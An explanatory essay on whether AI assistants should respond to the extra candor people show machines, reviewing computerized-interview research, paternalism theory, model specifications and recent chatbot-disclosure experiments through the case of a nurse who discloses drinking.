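# Should AI assistants counteract the extra candor people show to machines?

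## The question and the ideas it depends on

People often tell a computer things about themselves that they would keep from a human interviewer, especially about drugs, sex, illness and other stigmatized subjects. Psychiatrists and survey researchers noticed this decades ago and used computers to interview patients and screen blood donors for HIV risk. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more on a computer, on average, than in an interview or on paper. They also warned that if computers give people a false sense of privacy, then the world has discovered "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people".

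In a computerized interview, a computer asks questions, usually from a list that a clinic or survey team wrote, and records the answers. With an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user decides what to bring up, often while trying to get something else done. The people who build assistants can therefore choose to leave the resulting candor alone or have the assistant, or the service around it, respond to it.

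Suppose a nurse who has missed several shifts asks an assistant to draft a letter to her manager about them, and adds that she has been drinking before work. The assistant can write a serviceable letter without that fact, but it can't give her good advice. American nurses with a substance use disorder can sometimes enter an alternative-to-discipline program, which lets them avoid disciplinary action and return to work under supervision. Bettinardi-Angres, Pickett and Patrick, in *Substance Use Disorders and Accessing Alternative-to-Discipline Programs*, note that nurses can find it confusing to get into one. An assistant told only about the missed shifts would have little reason to mention such a program. Yet the nurse could lose her licence if her manager or the licensing board saw what she wrote about drinking.

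### Candor and its audience

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself. Weisband and Kiesler used the term broadly, counting consumers' complaints as well as criminal records. They classed a question as sensitive if it asked for something people do not normally discuss with casual acquaintances or colleagues. The nurse's drinking is plainly sensitive by that test, though her missed shifts probably are not.

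Extra candor is narrower, covering only what a person tells a machine but would not have told a human in the same situation. If the nurse would have said the same thing to a friend helping her with the letter, her remark is candid but is not extra candor.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is the usual explanation for what people hold back from each other. The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* describes misreporting on sensitive topics as common and largely situational. If concealment were instead a fixed character trait, talking to a machine could hardly change what people admit.

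Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, find the term imprecise, because it leaves open who desires the answer and why the speaker should care. A nurse who hides her drinking may want to look good, but she may also just want to keep her job. They propose that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold together:

- The speaker has some person or organization in mind (possibly herself).
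- She thinks that this party can learn or infer her answer.
- She has a view about which answer it would prefer.
- She expects a cost, to herself or to others, if she gives a different one.

All four conditions are met when the nurse is in her manager's office. When she is talking to an assistant, any of them may not be met, and if even one isn't, she no longer has a reason to hide.

What an assistant ought to do depends on which one drops out. Weisband and Kiesler list several of researchers' explanations for candor toward computers, among them inattention to the audience, an illusion of privacy and a sense that answers "disappear" into the machine. A nurse who isn't thinking about readers at all may only need a reminder. A nurse who believes that nobody can read the chat has a false belief, which information could correct. But she might also know exactly who can read it and find it easier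 to type to something that won't look shocked, in which case she has made no mistake.

Her perceived audience is the people she believes will see what she writes, not everyone who can see it. Blair and colleagues' examples of parties a survey respondent might have in mind include the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, an employer, the state, and whoever reads the answers afterwards. An assistant's user has a similar list to consider, but less to remind her of it, because no interviewer is present.

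### Compared with whom?

Researchers usually detect extra candor through a mode effect, a difference in answers that comes from how someone puts the question (in person, on paper or by computer). The arithmetic is simple and has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that a share π* of nurses really do drink before work, and that a survey finds a share π. The survey's bias is π − π*, which is negative when people under-report. Now run the survey twice, once by computer and once with an interviewer. The mode effect is the difference between the two biases:

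(π_computer − π*) − (π_interviewer − π*) = π_computer − π_interviewer

The true share cancels out when one mode's figure is subtracted from the other's, so researchers can measure a mode effect without knowing the truth. For the same reason, a mode effect alone can't show which set of answers is nearer the truth, as Lück, Schumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement*. Suppose 12% of nurses admit to drinking when a computer asks and 8% when an interviewer asks. The computer figure is closer if the true share is 15%, but if it is 9%, the interviewer figure is closer, because it is one point too low while the computer figure is three points too high. For stigmatized behavior, the higher figure is usually the better guess, since few people have a motive to confess falsely, though careless answers could also raise it.

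Lück and colleagues divide mode effects into selection effects, which arise because different people take part in different modes, and measurement effects, which arise because the same people would answer differently in each mode. Extra candor is only one kind of measurement effect. For example, people may report fewer children in a web survey than in an interview because the form repeats its questions for every child and no interviewer is there to encourage them to continue. Selection is a particular problem with assistants because people choose whether to use them. If chat logs contain many confessions, assistants may make people more candid, or people with something to confess may be more likely to seek out an assistant.

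The size of the extra candor also depends on what the machine is compared with. Weisband and Kiesler's average effect was about three times as large when computers were compared with face-to-face interviews as when they were compared with paper forms. Since a paper form has no listener in the room either, much of the computer's apparent effect may come from the absence of an interviewer. The kind of machine can matter too. In one experiment that Weisband and Kiesler describe, people revealed less to a talking face on a screen than to plain text.

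Studies of AI systems often let participants decide what to compare their candor against. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI support for healthier habits, people said they had told an AI diary more than they would normally tell others. One participant described things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". This participant was comparing the diary with friends, and their reason was partly reluctance to be a burden, which is different from fear of judgment.

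Almost anything the nurse says about her drinking counts as extra candor compared with what she would tell her manager, but perhaps none of it does compared with what she would tell her own doctor. The doctor, however, has a duty of confidentiality that she may wrongly assume the assistant shares. The most useful baseline is probably the person she would otherwise have asked for the same help. That person will differ from user to user, so a single number for how much more people tell an AI is of limited use by itself.

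### Four answers

The simplest answer is to leave candor alone. The assistant draws on what the nurse disclosed when advising her, keeps it out of the letter unless she wants it included, and doesn't comment on her having shared it. Defenders of this approach think that frankness makes the help useful and that adults can decide what to reveal. They also worry about a chilling effect, in which people hold back useful speech or don't seek help because they fear being observed. If a privacy notice makes the nurse close the window, she may not ask anyone else.

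Others would give her a just-in-time warning, a notice that appears when a user is about to disclose something sensitive. The nurse might see a notice that her employer can read chats on a work account, if that is so. The warning is meant to make her perceived audience match the real one, and it leaves the decision to her.

A third group of proposals would slow her down or edit what she discloses. Friction is a delay, question or extra step that gives a person a chance to reconsider before acting. For example, the service might prompt her to confirm that she wants to send the sentence about drinking. Redaction removes or generalizes identifying or sensitive details before the service sends or stores a message. Software on her own phone could turn "drinking before work" into "a health problem". That would make both the record and the advice vaguer, and she may never hear about the program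 that could save her licence. Removing her name and her hospital would weaken the advice much less.

Another option is to change who can read the conversation and leave the nurse's behavior as it is. A company can delete chats sooner or restrict its staff's access to them, an employer can give up its right to read them, and a legislature can protect some conversations from courts. These measures try to make the nurse's belief about her privacy true instead of correcting it with a warning. Weisband and Kiesler suggested in 1996 that organizational and legal policies might be inappropriate if people perceived their communications through computers as safe.

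These answers can be combined. Someone might favor strict limits on access and still want a warning until those limits exist.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Much of the disagreement over warnings and friction is about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) analyzes it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes this will benefit them. If an assistant pressed the nurse to stay off the ward for her patients' sake, it would still need a justification, but it would not be acting paternalistically toward her, because it would not be interfering only for her benefit.

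John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge is the standard way to distinguish two forms of paternalism. A man is about to cross, and we can't warn him because we share no language. Soft paternalism allows us to interfere only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, so we may hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does and still wants to cross, we must let him. Hard paternalism allows us, at least sometimes, to override even an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good, so we might still stop him.

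If the nurse does not know that her hospital can read the chat, she is like the man who hasn't heard about the bridge. Telling her is among the mildest forms of soft paternalism, and arguably isn't interference at all. Asking her once to confirm is still soft. An assistant that deleted the sentence against her wishes, or refused to discuss her drinking after she had understood the risk and chosen to go on, would be practicing hard paternalism. I think a warning repeated every time she mentioned alcohol would also be hard paternalism on most readings.

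The hard cases are those where it is unclear whether a choice is voluntary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes hard paternalism, which interferes with voluntary choices that concern oneself, from soft paternalism, which interferes with substantially nonvoluntary ones. The chapter *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) examines his account critically. A nurse who has a vague idea that "the company might look at this" is only partly informed. People dispute how much she has to understand before her disclosure counts as voluntary, and they can disagree about this even if they agree on everything else.

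Restricting who can read the chats interferes with companies and employers more than with the nurse. Whether it is paternalistic depends on whether she knew that others would read them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a ban on making cigarettes, which protects smokers who consented to the risk, with a ban on pollution, which protects people who did not. Limits on access look like the cigarette ban if users knowingly accept that others will read their chats, but more like the pollution ban if they have no idea.

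### What a model specification is

A model specification is a developer's published description of how its AI models should behave. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have and is used in training it. These documents are relevant to the nurse's case because they take positions on honesty, autonomy and paternalism. The new Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also discusses a user who might regret sending an angry email.

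A specification is a target, and a model may fall short of it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually aims zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior. The post also explains that the Model Spec covers the model but leaves out much of the product around it, such as memory features and monitoring. A specification could therefore require an assistant to be truthful with the nurse about her privacy, while the company decides elsewhere how long to keep her chat.

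### Three questions that people run together

The older work on computer forms does not show whether people are more candid with assistants than with other people. The evidence on talking machines is mixed. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites research in which people talked to a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent, and the spread of topics they chose did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence against extra candor, because people could have gone deeper into the same topics with one listener than with another.

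Whether the candor harms anyone is a separate question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analyzed chats donated by users of companion chatbots. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. These figures show that people confide very sensitive things, but not that confiding made anyone worse off, since people in distress may have more to confide. Harm also doesn't require *extra* candor. If the nurse's manager reads the chat, the nurse is in the same trouble whether or not she would have told a friend. The case for warning her about a reader she doesn't know of would therefore hold even if people were no franker with assistants than with each other.

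Even if candor does harm some users, the assistant may be the wrong party to act. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards outside the model. It may have no way to tell whether the nurse is on a hospital account or her own phone. Staying silent could expose her, but a false alarm could just as easily drive her away from help. The company that stores the chat has far more information about who can open it and, unlike the assistant, can change who has access.

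## How much more people tell a computer

Experiments on computerized interviewing, which began long before chatbots, show how large the extra candor is and what it depends on. A few found no extra candor, or found that people were less candid with the computer.

### Studies up to 1994

Weisband and Kiesler summarized each of their 39 studies with a single statistic, d. They subtracted the comparison group's average disclosure from the computer group's and divided the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. The mean d across the studies was 0.33. If disclosure scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the computer group disclosed more than about 63% of people in the comparison group did, compared with 50% if the computer made no difference.

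The studies' results varied far more than chance could explain. When Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers, the mean fell to 0.21, which corresponds to about 58%.

Part of the disagreement came from whether the computer replaced an interviewer or a paper form. Compared with face-to-face interviews, d was 0.62, so a typical person at the computer disclosed more than about 73% of interviewees did. Compared with paper forms, d was only 0.20. It was also higher for sensitive measures (0.35) than for the rest (0.16). Weisband and Kiesler had predicted both patterns, reasoning that a computer removes cues that remind people of an audience, and that such cues matter most when people have something to hide.

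They also expected a larger effect among medical and psychiatric patients, because people whose lives depend heavily on others' decisions have more to fear from what they reveal. Patients did show a larger effect than students (0.29) or other adults (0.16). That fits the theory, but another possible explanation is that the patients knew less about computers. The nurse with a licence to lose is arguably in a similar position to the patients.

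The effect also shrank over time. The mean d was 0.63 for studies published between 1969 and 1982, 0.28 for 1983 to 1986, and 0.44 for 1987 to 1991. Studies from 1992 to 1994 showed a significantly smaller effect than both the earliest group and the 1987–1991 group. The early researchers had asked more sensitive questions and recruited more patients, which could have inflated their results, but the effect still varied with publication year when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive measures or only at patients.

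### Computers against paper

Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, considered only behaviors people have reason to hide: substance use, sexual behavior, delinquency, and a category they call victimization, which covers abuse and attempted suicide. They compared computers only with paper, so respondents filled in the answers themselves either way. They excluded studies that could link sensitive answers to a named person. Their 460 comparisons came from 48 samples and about 125,000 people, mostly adolescents or young adults, in surveys between 1991 and 2010.

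The pooled odds ratio was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Odds are the number of people who admit something divided by the number who don't. If 10% of people admit a behavior on paper, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.111. Multiplying by 1.19 gives odds of 0.132, which converts to 11.7%. Out of 1,000 people, about 117 would admit the behavior on a computer and 100 on paper. Most of the people who admit it on a computer would therefore have admitted it on paper too.

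Gnambs and Kaspar also give a higher estimate, 1.51, after adjusting for features of the surveys and the questions. At that ratio, 10% on paper becomes 14.4% on a computer.

There is a wrinkle in how they calculate these figures. They call them odds ratios, but the formula they print divides the proportion who said yes on the computer by the proportion who said yes on paper. That is a ratio of proportions, and their conclusion reads the 1.51 in the same way, as a prevalence 1.51 times higher. For rare behaviors the two readings nearly agree, but for common ones they come apart:

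| Admit on paper | Ratio | Admit on computer, if an odds ratio | Admit on computer, if a ratio of proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.19 | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 1.51 | 14.4% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 1.19 | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 1.51 | 60.2% | 75.5% |

The 1.51 calls for more caution than the formula. It is a statistical model's prediction for a moderately sensitive behavior in an American survey in 2008. The same model predicts 1.14 for 2005 and 0.96 for 2000, and the 2000 figure would mean slightly less disclosure on a computer than on paper. The pooled 1.19 is the safer figure for the period as a whole.

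Sexual behavior showed the largest effect, at 1.29, followed by substance use at 1.17. The estimates for delinquency (1.14) and victimization (1.07) were not statistically significant. Gnambs and Kaspar measured how sensitive each behavior was by comparing how many American teenagers skipped the question about it with how many admitted to it. In a large national survey, about 63 teenagers left the heroin question blank for every 100 who admitted using it, compared with about six for marijuana. Using a computer increased reports more for behaviors that were more sensitive by this measure.

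Whether other test takers were nearby mattered more than any other feature of the procedure. The predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were nearby. (These are also predictions for 2008, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.) Whether an interviewer stayed in the room made no significant difference, perhaps because the interviewer didn't ask the questions in these studies.

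Single experiments can produce much larger differences. Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 adolescent males in a national survey to a paper questionnaire or to audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, in which people hear the questions through headphones and key in their answers. Estimates of sex between males, injection drug use and sexual contact with people who inject drugs were all at least three times as high on the computer. In Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998), one prevention expert said that if the findings were correct, the statistics behind national policy could all be underestimates.

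Ratios this large are easier to get when few people say yes. If 1% of boys report injecting drugs on paper and 3% on a computer, the ratio is three, but two boys in a hundred pressing the wrong key or joking would be enough to produce the difference. Reading may also have played a part. The computer in this experiment read the questions aloud, and paper forms can be hard for less literate teenagers, according to Education Week. Across all the studies they collected, Gnambs and Kaspar found no advantage for surveys with audio, although they suspect it would help groups with low literacy, who were underrepresented in those studies.

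*An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* (Beebe et al., 1998) reports an experiment in which 368 adolescents answered questions about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse, either on paper or on a computer. Those who used paper reported more of most behaviors than those who used a computer, and the computer users who sat very close to other students reported the least. A neighbor can read an upright screen more easily than a sheet of paper shielded by someone's arm.

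### Why social desirability scores barely move

People mostly haven't scored lower on a computer than on paper in tests that measure the wish to look good. One would expect lower scores if computers made people worry less about looking good. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* pooled comparisons of paper and computer for social desirability scales (3,746 people), personality tests (2,951) and measures of psychopathology (16,034). The overall effect was 0.01, which is practically nothing, and supervising the session made no difference.

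This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on drugs and sex. Social desirability scales are meant to detect people who describe themselves too favorably in general, so that researchers can correct their other answers (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021, *Are social desirability scales desirable?*). A typical item is "I never regret my decisions". Agreeing may be vain, but few people expect to lose a job or a friend by admitting to regrets, and expecting some harm from a truthful answer is one of Blair and colleagues' conditions for misreporting. Admitting to heroin use can carry those risks, and a computer could make that admission feel safer without making people describe themselves less favorably in general.

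The two results are also closer in size than they seem. By a standard conversion, an odds ratio of 1.19 corresponds to a d of about 0.10, so computers had a very small effect on admitting specific behaviors and none on general self-flattery. Because both meta-analyses compared computers with paper, neither is evidence against the much larger gap between computers and live interviewers.

The psychopathology result is harder to explain, because questions about psychiatric symptoms can be as embarrassing as questions about drugs. Perhaps the questionnaires add up so many items, most of them mild, that franker answers to one or two would hardly change the total. Or people may be about as frank about their symptoms on paper as on a screen. That would fit poorly with Weisband and Kiesler, who counted many psychiatric tests among their sensitive measures, though the effect they found had already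 shrunk considerably by the 1990s.

At least one experiment found a difference on these scales. Joinson (1999), in *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, had people answer on the web or on paper, either anonymously or not. Social desirability scores were lower on the web, and lower again when people were anonymous. But this was early in the web's history, and a single experiment is weak evidence against the pooled result.

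### What makes people more candid

Researchers have proposed four main reasons people tell a computer more: they fear judgment less, they think they have more privacy than they do, they become absorbed in the task, or they are responding to the machine's novelty. The evidence is strongest for reduced fear of judgment.

People may hold back more when another person is receiving their answers. That would explain why replacing an interviewer with a computer has more effect than replacing a paper form, and why the gap is larger for sensitive questions than for dull ones. It also fits an experiment by Chang and Krosnick (2010), who randomly assigned people to answer questions either on a computer or by speaking to an interviewer over an intercom. The computer group showed less social desirability bias, so a live interviewer was apparently enough to make people more guarded, even without sitting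 across from them.

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), came closer to isolating the effect of believing that someone is listening. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk with an animated interviewer, which began with small talk, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, nodding and offering sympathy along the way. The experimenters told some participants that a computer program was running the character, and others that a colleague in another room was controlling it like a puppet and could see and hear them. Regardless of what they told participants, they had a program control the character in some sessions and a hidden person control it in others, so participants were often wrong about who was there.

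The experimenters excluded people who misremembered what they had been told, and sessions in which the hidden operator had learned what the participant was told, leaving 154 participants. Those who believed a computer was in control scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, against 18.6 for those who believed a person was. They also scored lower on impression management, at 56.3 against 59.8. Who was really in control made no detectable difference to either score. One participant who knew people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

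The differences are modest, and the questionnaires measured how afraid people felt and how favorably they described themselves, not how much they disclosed. USC Today, reporting on the team's later journal article, wrote that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing. The experiment is still unusually relevant to the nurse because some participants were unknowingly observed by a human and were no more guarded than those who had no human audience.

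The experiment doesn't separate fear of judgment from a sense of privacy, because telling people that a colleague is watching changes both. Experiments with animated faces help separate the two. In *Why Do Survey Respondents Disclose More When Computers Ask the Questions?*, Lind, Schober and colleagues (2013) questioned 235 people in four ways: through a human interviewer in person, a recorded voice with no face, and two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. All four used the same person's voice. Answers to ten questions differed between the human interviewer and the voice alone, and on most of these, people disclosed more to the voice alone than in any other condition. Adding an animated face removed much of the extra disclosure, even though people were still answering a computer.

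A face can inhibit people even when nobody is behind it, as in the older talking-face experiment. But Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished study in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people as a real interviewer did. Perhaps the face has to seem responsive. The inhibition does not necessarily wear off. Gratch and colleagues cite research in which people who dealt repeatedly with an animated character described themselves more and more flatteringly, while people who used a text system did so less over time.

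These findings suggest that people hold back both because they believe someone is there and because they simply feel looked at. Better information could change the belief, but it might do little about the feeling. Someone who knows their words are being recorded may still find it easier to confess in a text box than face to face.

#### Privacy, real and imagined

Privacy also matters, but it isn't clear how much of it is an illusion. Gnambs and Kaspar distinguish anonymity (whether anyone can link an answer to the person who gave it) from privacy (whether people who matter to the respondent will see it). They cite an experiment by DiLillo and colleagues in which people thought computer and paper surveys were equally anonymous but the computer was more confidential. That belief could be accurate, since a parent or classmate might pick up a completed form left on a desk, whereas an answer on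 a computer usually leaves the screen when the next question appears.

The experiments on bystanders partly fit this reading. Gnambs and Kaspar describe research in which a parent's presence made teenagers report less drinking and marijuana use on paper but not on a computer. In the pooled data, however, the computer's advantage was greatest when people were alone. If it came mainly from hiding answers from people nearby, it should have been greatest in a crowded room. This may be because computers hide answers from a parent across the room but can expose them in a packed school computer lab.

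None of this shows what respondents believed about the people who would later hold the data. To demonstrate an illusion of privacy, researchers would have to ask people who they thought could read their answers and compare that with who really could. Most of the computerized interviewing studies didn't do this. Gratch and colleagues created a false belief on purpose, which shows that an illusion can make people less guarded, but not how common such illusions are when nobody is trying to create them.

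#### Absorption and novelty

In the absorption explanation, people concentrate on the screen and forget where they are. Joinson connects this to deindividuation, the theory that people regulate their behavior less when they feel unaccountable and lose awareness of themselves. If this explains candor, people might give hostile or careless answers as readily as honest ones. But there is little direct evidence for it. Lower social desirability scores on the web fit absorption and feeling safe equally well. If shutting out the room were important, one might also expect headphones to increase candor, but in Gnambs and Kaspar's analysis the predicted ratio was 1.36 with audio and 1.40 without.

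The evidence is mixed on whether people told computers more because computers were new to them. In 1996 this explanation looked promising, because people who didn't understand computers might have been careless about what they typed, and the effect did shrink as computers became familiar. But students probably knew more about computers than other adults did, and the effect was no smaller among them. Weisband and Kiesler also cite research in which computer scientists, who should have known that their answers didn't vanish once typed, disclosed even more than other people.

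The decline did not continue steadily in later surveys. In Gnambs and Kaspar's model, the ratio of computer to paper reports fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. They suggest that web surveys may have made computers feel new again. That could be right, but if every rise can be attributed to some novelty, the explanation is difficult to test. The early decline may also have had more ordinary causes. Some early programs didn't let people go back and change an answer, so people may have disclosed things by accident that they would have crossed out on paper. By the 1990s, forms on a screen looked much more like paper forms.

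### Are the extra admissions true?

The extra things people admit to a computer are probably true in most cases, at least for drug use and bad grades. Checks on reports of sexual behavior have given conflicting results, and researchers have rarely tested any of these reports against anything but other reports.

People conceal a great deal, so when two ways of asking produce different figures, the higher one is usually the better guess. According to one review that Gnambs and Kaspar cite, surveys put smoking rates up to nine percentage points below what biological tests indicate. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that women in face-to-face interviews reported only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States.

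Several outside checks support the view that people answer more truthfully on a computer. Kreuter and colleagues, whose work Gnambs and Kaspar summarize, compared former students' accounts of their academic performance with university records. People hid bad grades significantly less in a web survey than on the telephone. Hewett and colleagues found that answers to an audio computer survey predicted actual sexually transmitted infections better than answers to an interviewer did. In a randomized trial with urine tests, van Griensven and colleagues found that reports of drug use were more accurate on a handheld computer than on paper, although Gnambs and Kaspar call this analysis only descriptive. Chang and Krosnick offer indirect support, finding that answers given on the computer were more strongly related to other measures they should correlate with.

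The evidence that people tell a computer more is weaker for sexual behavior in poorer countries. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes in Sexual Behavior*, a review of surveys in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, found that only 3 of 20 studies had compared computer and face-to-face reports with biological markers. Some of these tests detect traces of semen, which can show that a person who denied having sex in the past two days did have it. Kelly and colleagues found that denials despite a positive test were significantly more common among people who answered by computer. Mensch and colleagues found the opposite, with people at the computer 0.8 times as likely to deny recent sex despite a positive test, but that result could have been due to chance. *Change in condom and other barrier method use* describes a study in Zimbabwe in which researchers randomly assigned 450 women to a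 computer and 460 to an interviewer and checked their answers against a biomarker. The results for the two groups did not differ significantly.

Tests like these are better at detecting false denials than false confessions. A positive result contradicts a denial, but a negative result may only mean that the traces have faded. A urine test can't disprove a claim to have used heroin last year, for example. If computers did cause some people to claim things they had never done, most biological tests would miss it.

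Gnambs and Kaspar cite work by Lelkes and colleagues in which anonymity led people to report more undesirable behavior but made their reports less accurate. People may take less care with their answers when they will never have to account for them.

*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* describes a study of sex workers near Mombasa, Kenya. The 139 women and 259 men, who were joining an HIV trial, answered the same questions by computer and face to face. Many of the differences were what one would expect. Among the men, 10.8% reported injecting drugs when asked by computer and 2.3% when asked in person, and reports of having been raped were also more than twice as common on the computer. Most participants thought that people answered the computer more honestly. But 49.3% of the women told the computer that they had *paid* for sex, compared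 with 5.8% in person. The higher figure surprised the researchers, and many of the women probably took the question to be about receiving payment.

In the same study, participants were less likely to report sex work, anal sex and sex between males to the computer than to an interviewer. The trial was recruiting people who did these things, so some volunteers may have told the staff what they thought would get them in, and felt less need to say it to a computer. If so, the lower rates reported to the computer were more accurate.

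## Whether the effect carries over to AI assistants

People tell AI assistants a great deal, but experiments don't consistently show that they tell an assistant more than they would tell a person. Several found no difference, or found that people would rather confide in a human. The results for computerized interviews may therefore be a poor guide. An assistant also differs from a survey form in ways that could change how much people reveal:

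- The user starts the exchange. A survey can ask everyone about heroin, whereas an assistant usually learns about it only from users who bring it up. This should lower the share of people who reveal any particular fact, though users may volunteer things that no survey would have asked about.
- The assistant replies, often warmly. Sympathy and follow-up questions should raise disclosure. They could also make people feel watched, as responsive animated faces seem to.
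- It may keep details from earlier chats. This should raise disclosure over time if the advice improves as a result, and lower it among people who don't want a lasting record.
- The account often carries the user's name. This should lower disclosure, at least when the user thinks about it. Gnambs and Kaspar's results come from a more anonymous setting.
- The user wants help. A survey respondent usually gains nothing by admitting to drinking before work, but the nurse gets better advice. This should raise disclosure of whatever seems relevant to the problem.

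Studies of assistants also measure candor in different ways. Some researchers count what people reveal in their messages. Others ask people how much they revealed, or how much they would be willing to reveal in an imagined situation. People can misjudge how candid they were or would be, so counts are usually better evidence, provided the researchers count the right things.

### Human and machine listeners compared

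*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best-controlled comparisons. In the study, 492 university students in Germany wrote answers and read a stranger's answers in return, following a procedure that makes people feel close quickly. The researchers had collected the strangers' answers in advance, some from other students and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model asked to play fictional students.

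One part of the analysis covered 334 participants who answered the more personal questions, such as what they value most in a friendship. About half believed they were writing to a person and the rest believed they were writing to an AI. In both groups, some participants read the human answers and others read the AI's. A program scored the share of each participant's words that were about themselves, emotions or other people. The average score was 34.1 in both groups, although people who thought their partner was an AI wrote about 8% less.

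A rough calculation from these figures puts the effect of believing the listener was a machine at a d of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.23. That range includes the 0.20 that Weisband and Kiesler found when a computer replaced a paper form, but is well below the 0.62 they found when a computer replaced a face-to-face interviewer.

The experiment is weaker evidence about stigmatized subjects. The score rises with personal and emotional language, whatever the content, so "I love my family" would probably score higher than a plain statement about heroin. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone who was abusing alcohol or drugs or had mental health difficulties, which ruled out the people with most to hide from a human listener, including the nurse.

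*Digital confessions* reports another null result. Its 286 participants interacted with either a human or a chatbot, and the two groups rated their disclosures as similarly intimate. Participants feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, which may explain the lack of difference. Perceived anonymity was the only factor directly linked to how intimately people said they had disclosed. That link is only a correlation, because the experimenters varied the listener and its empathy but not anonymity.

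In one experiment, people said they would be more willing to confide in a doctor than in a chatbot. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some imagined a doctor in the room, some saw a chat with a doctor on a phone screen, and some saw the same chat with a bot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor on the screen and 3.85 with the chatbot. The difference between the doctor in person and the chatbot (d = 0.59) was nearly as large as Weisband and Kiesler's effect for face-to-face interviews, but in the opposite direction. People also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with a doctor.

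The difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract contrasts chatbots with "humans" in general. The comparison with the on-screen doctor was also compromised because many people thought the doctor's messages came from a machine. When asked whether they had chatted with a machine, the group that saw the doctor's messages averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale of agreement, against 5.9 for the chatbot group. The clearest finding is therefore that people preferred a doctor in the room to text on a phone. The experiment also didn't require participants to disclose anything.

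PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot, and found the conversation more emotionally supportive, when they believed it was human. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, whose participants were less afraid of judgment when they believed a computer was running the character. Perhaps people are less afraid of being judged by a computer but also see less point in confiding in it.

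Other experiments suggest that people are more open with machines. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational interfaces, describes work by Pickard and Roster in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. In another experiment Cox cites, people were more willing to give information to an "algorithm" than to either a person or an AI assistant. If that holds generally, an assistant with a name and a friendly manner may lose some of a plain computer's advantage. *The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact* (Zhou) reports three experiments in which chatbots eased people's worries about the impression they were making, with stronger effects when the information was sensitive. That supports the usual explanation for extra candor,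 but Zhou measured willingness to interact with the chatbot rather than actual disclosure.

These results are easier to reconcile if fear of judgment is only one of the things that affect whether people confide. An interviewer in a drug survey can judge respondents and offers them little in return, so replacing the interviewer with a computer mostly removes a reason to hold back. A doctor can judge patients too, but can also treat them, so replacing the doctor with a chatbot also removes a reason to confide. If so, the nurse should be franker with an assistant than with her manager, but not necessarily franker than with her own doctor. None of these experiments was designed to test that idea.

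### What users say about their own candor

Surveys and interviews suggest more extra candor than the experiments do. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and offers its own AI chat service, surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults for *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026). Among those who use AI, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts.

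The company has an interest in this finding, and the question is easy to answer yes to, because most people keep something from their colleagues or parents. A woman who discusses a rash with a chatbot and her doctor, but not with her colleagues, could truthfully answer yes. The comparison between parents and other users has a similar problem. DuckDuckGo reports that 43% of parents who use AI have told it something they have "never shared with another person", compared with 25% of AI users without children at home. Further down, however, it describes the same 43% as having told an AI something they had kept from their doctors, therapists, close friends, parents and children. That list leaves out spouses, for example, and parents also have children to keep things from.

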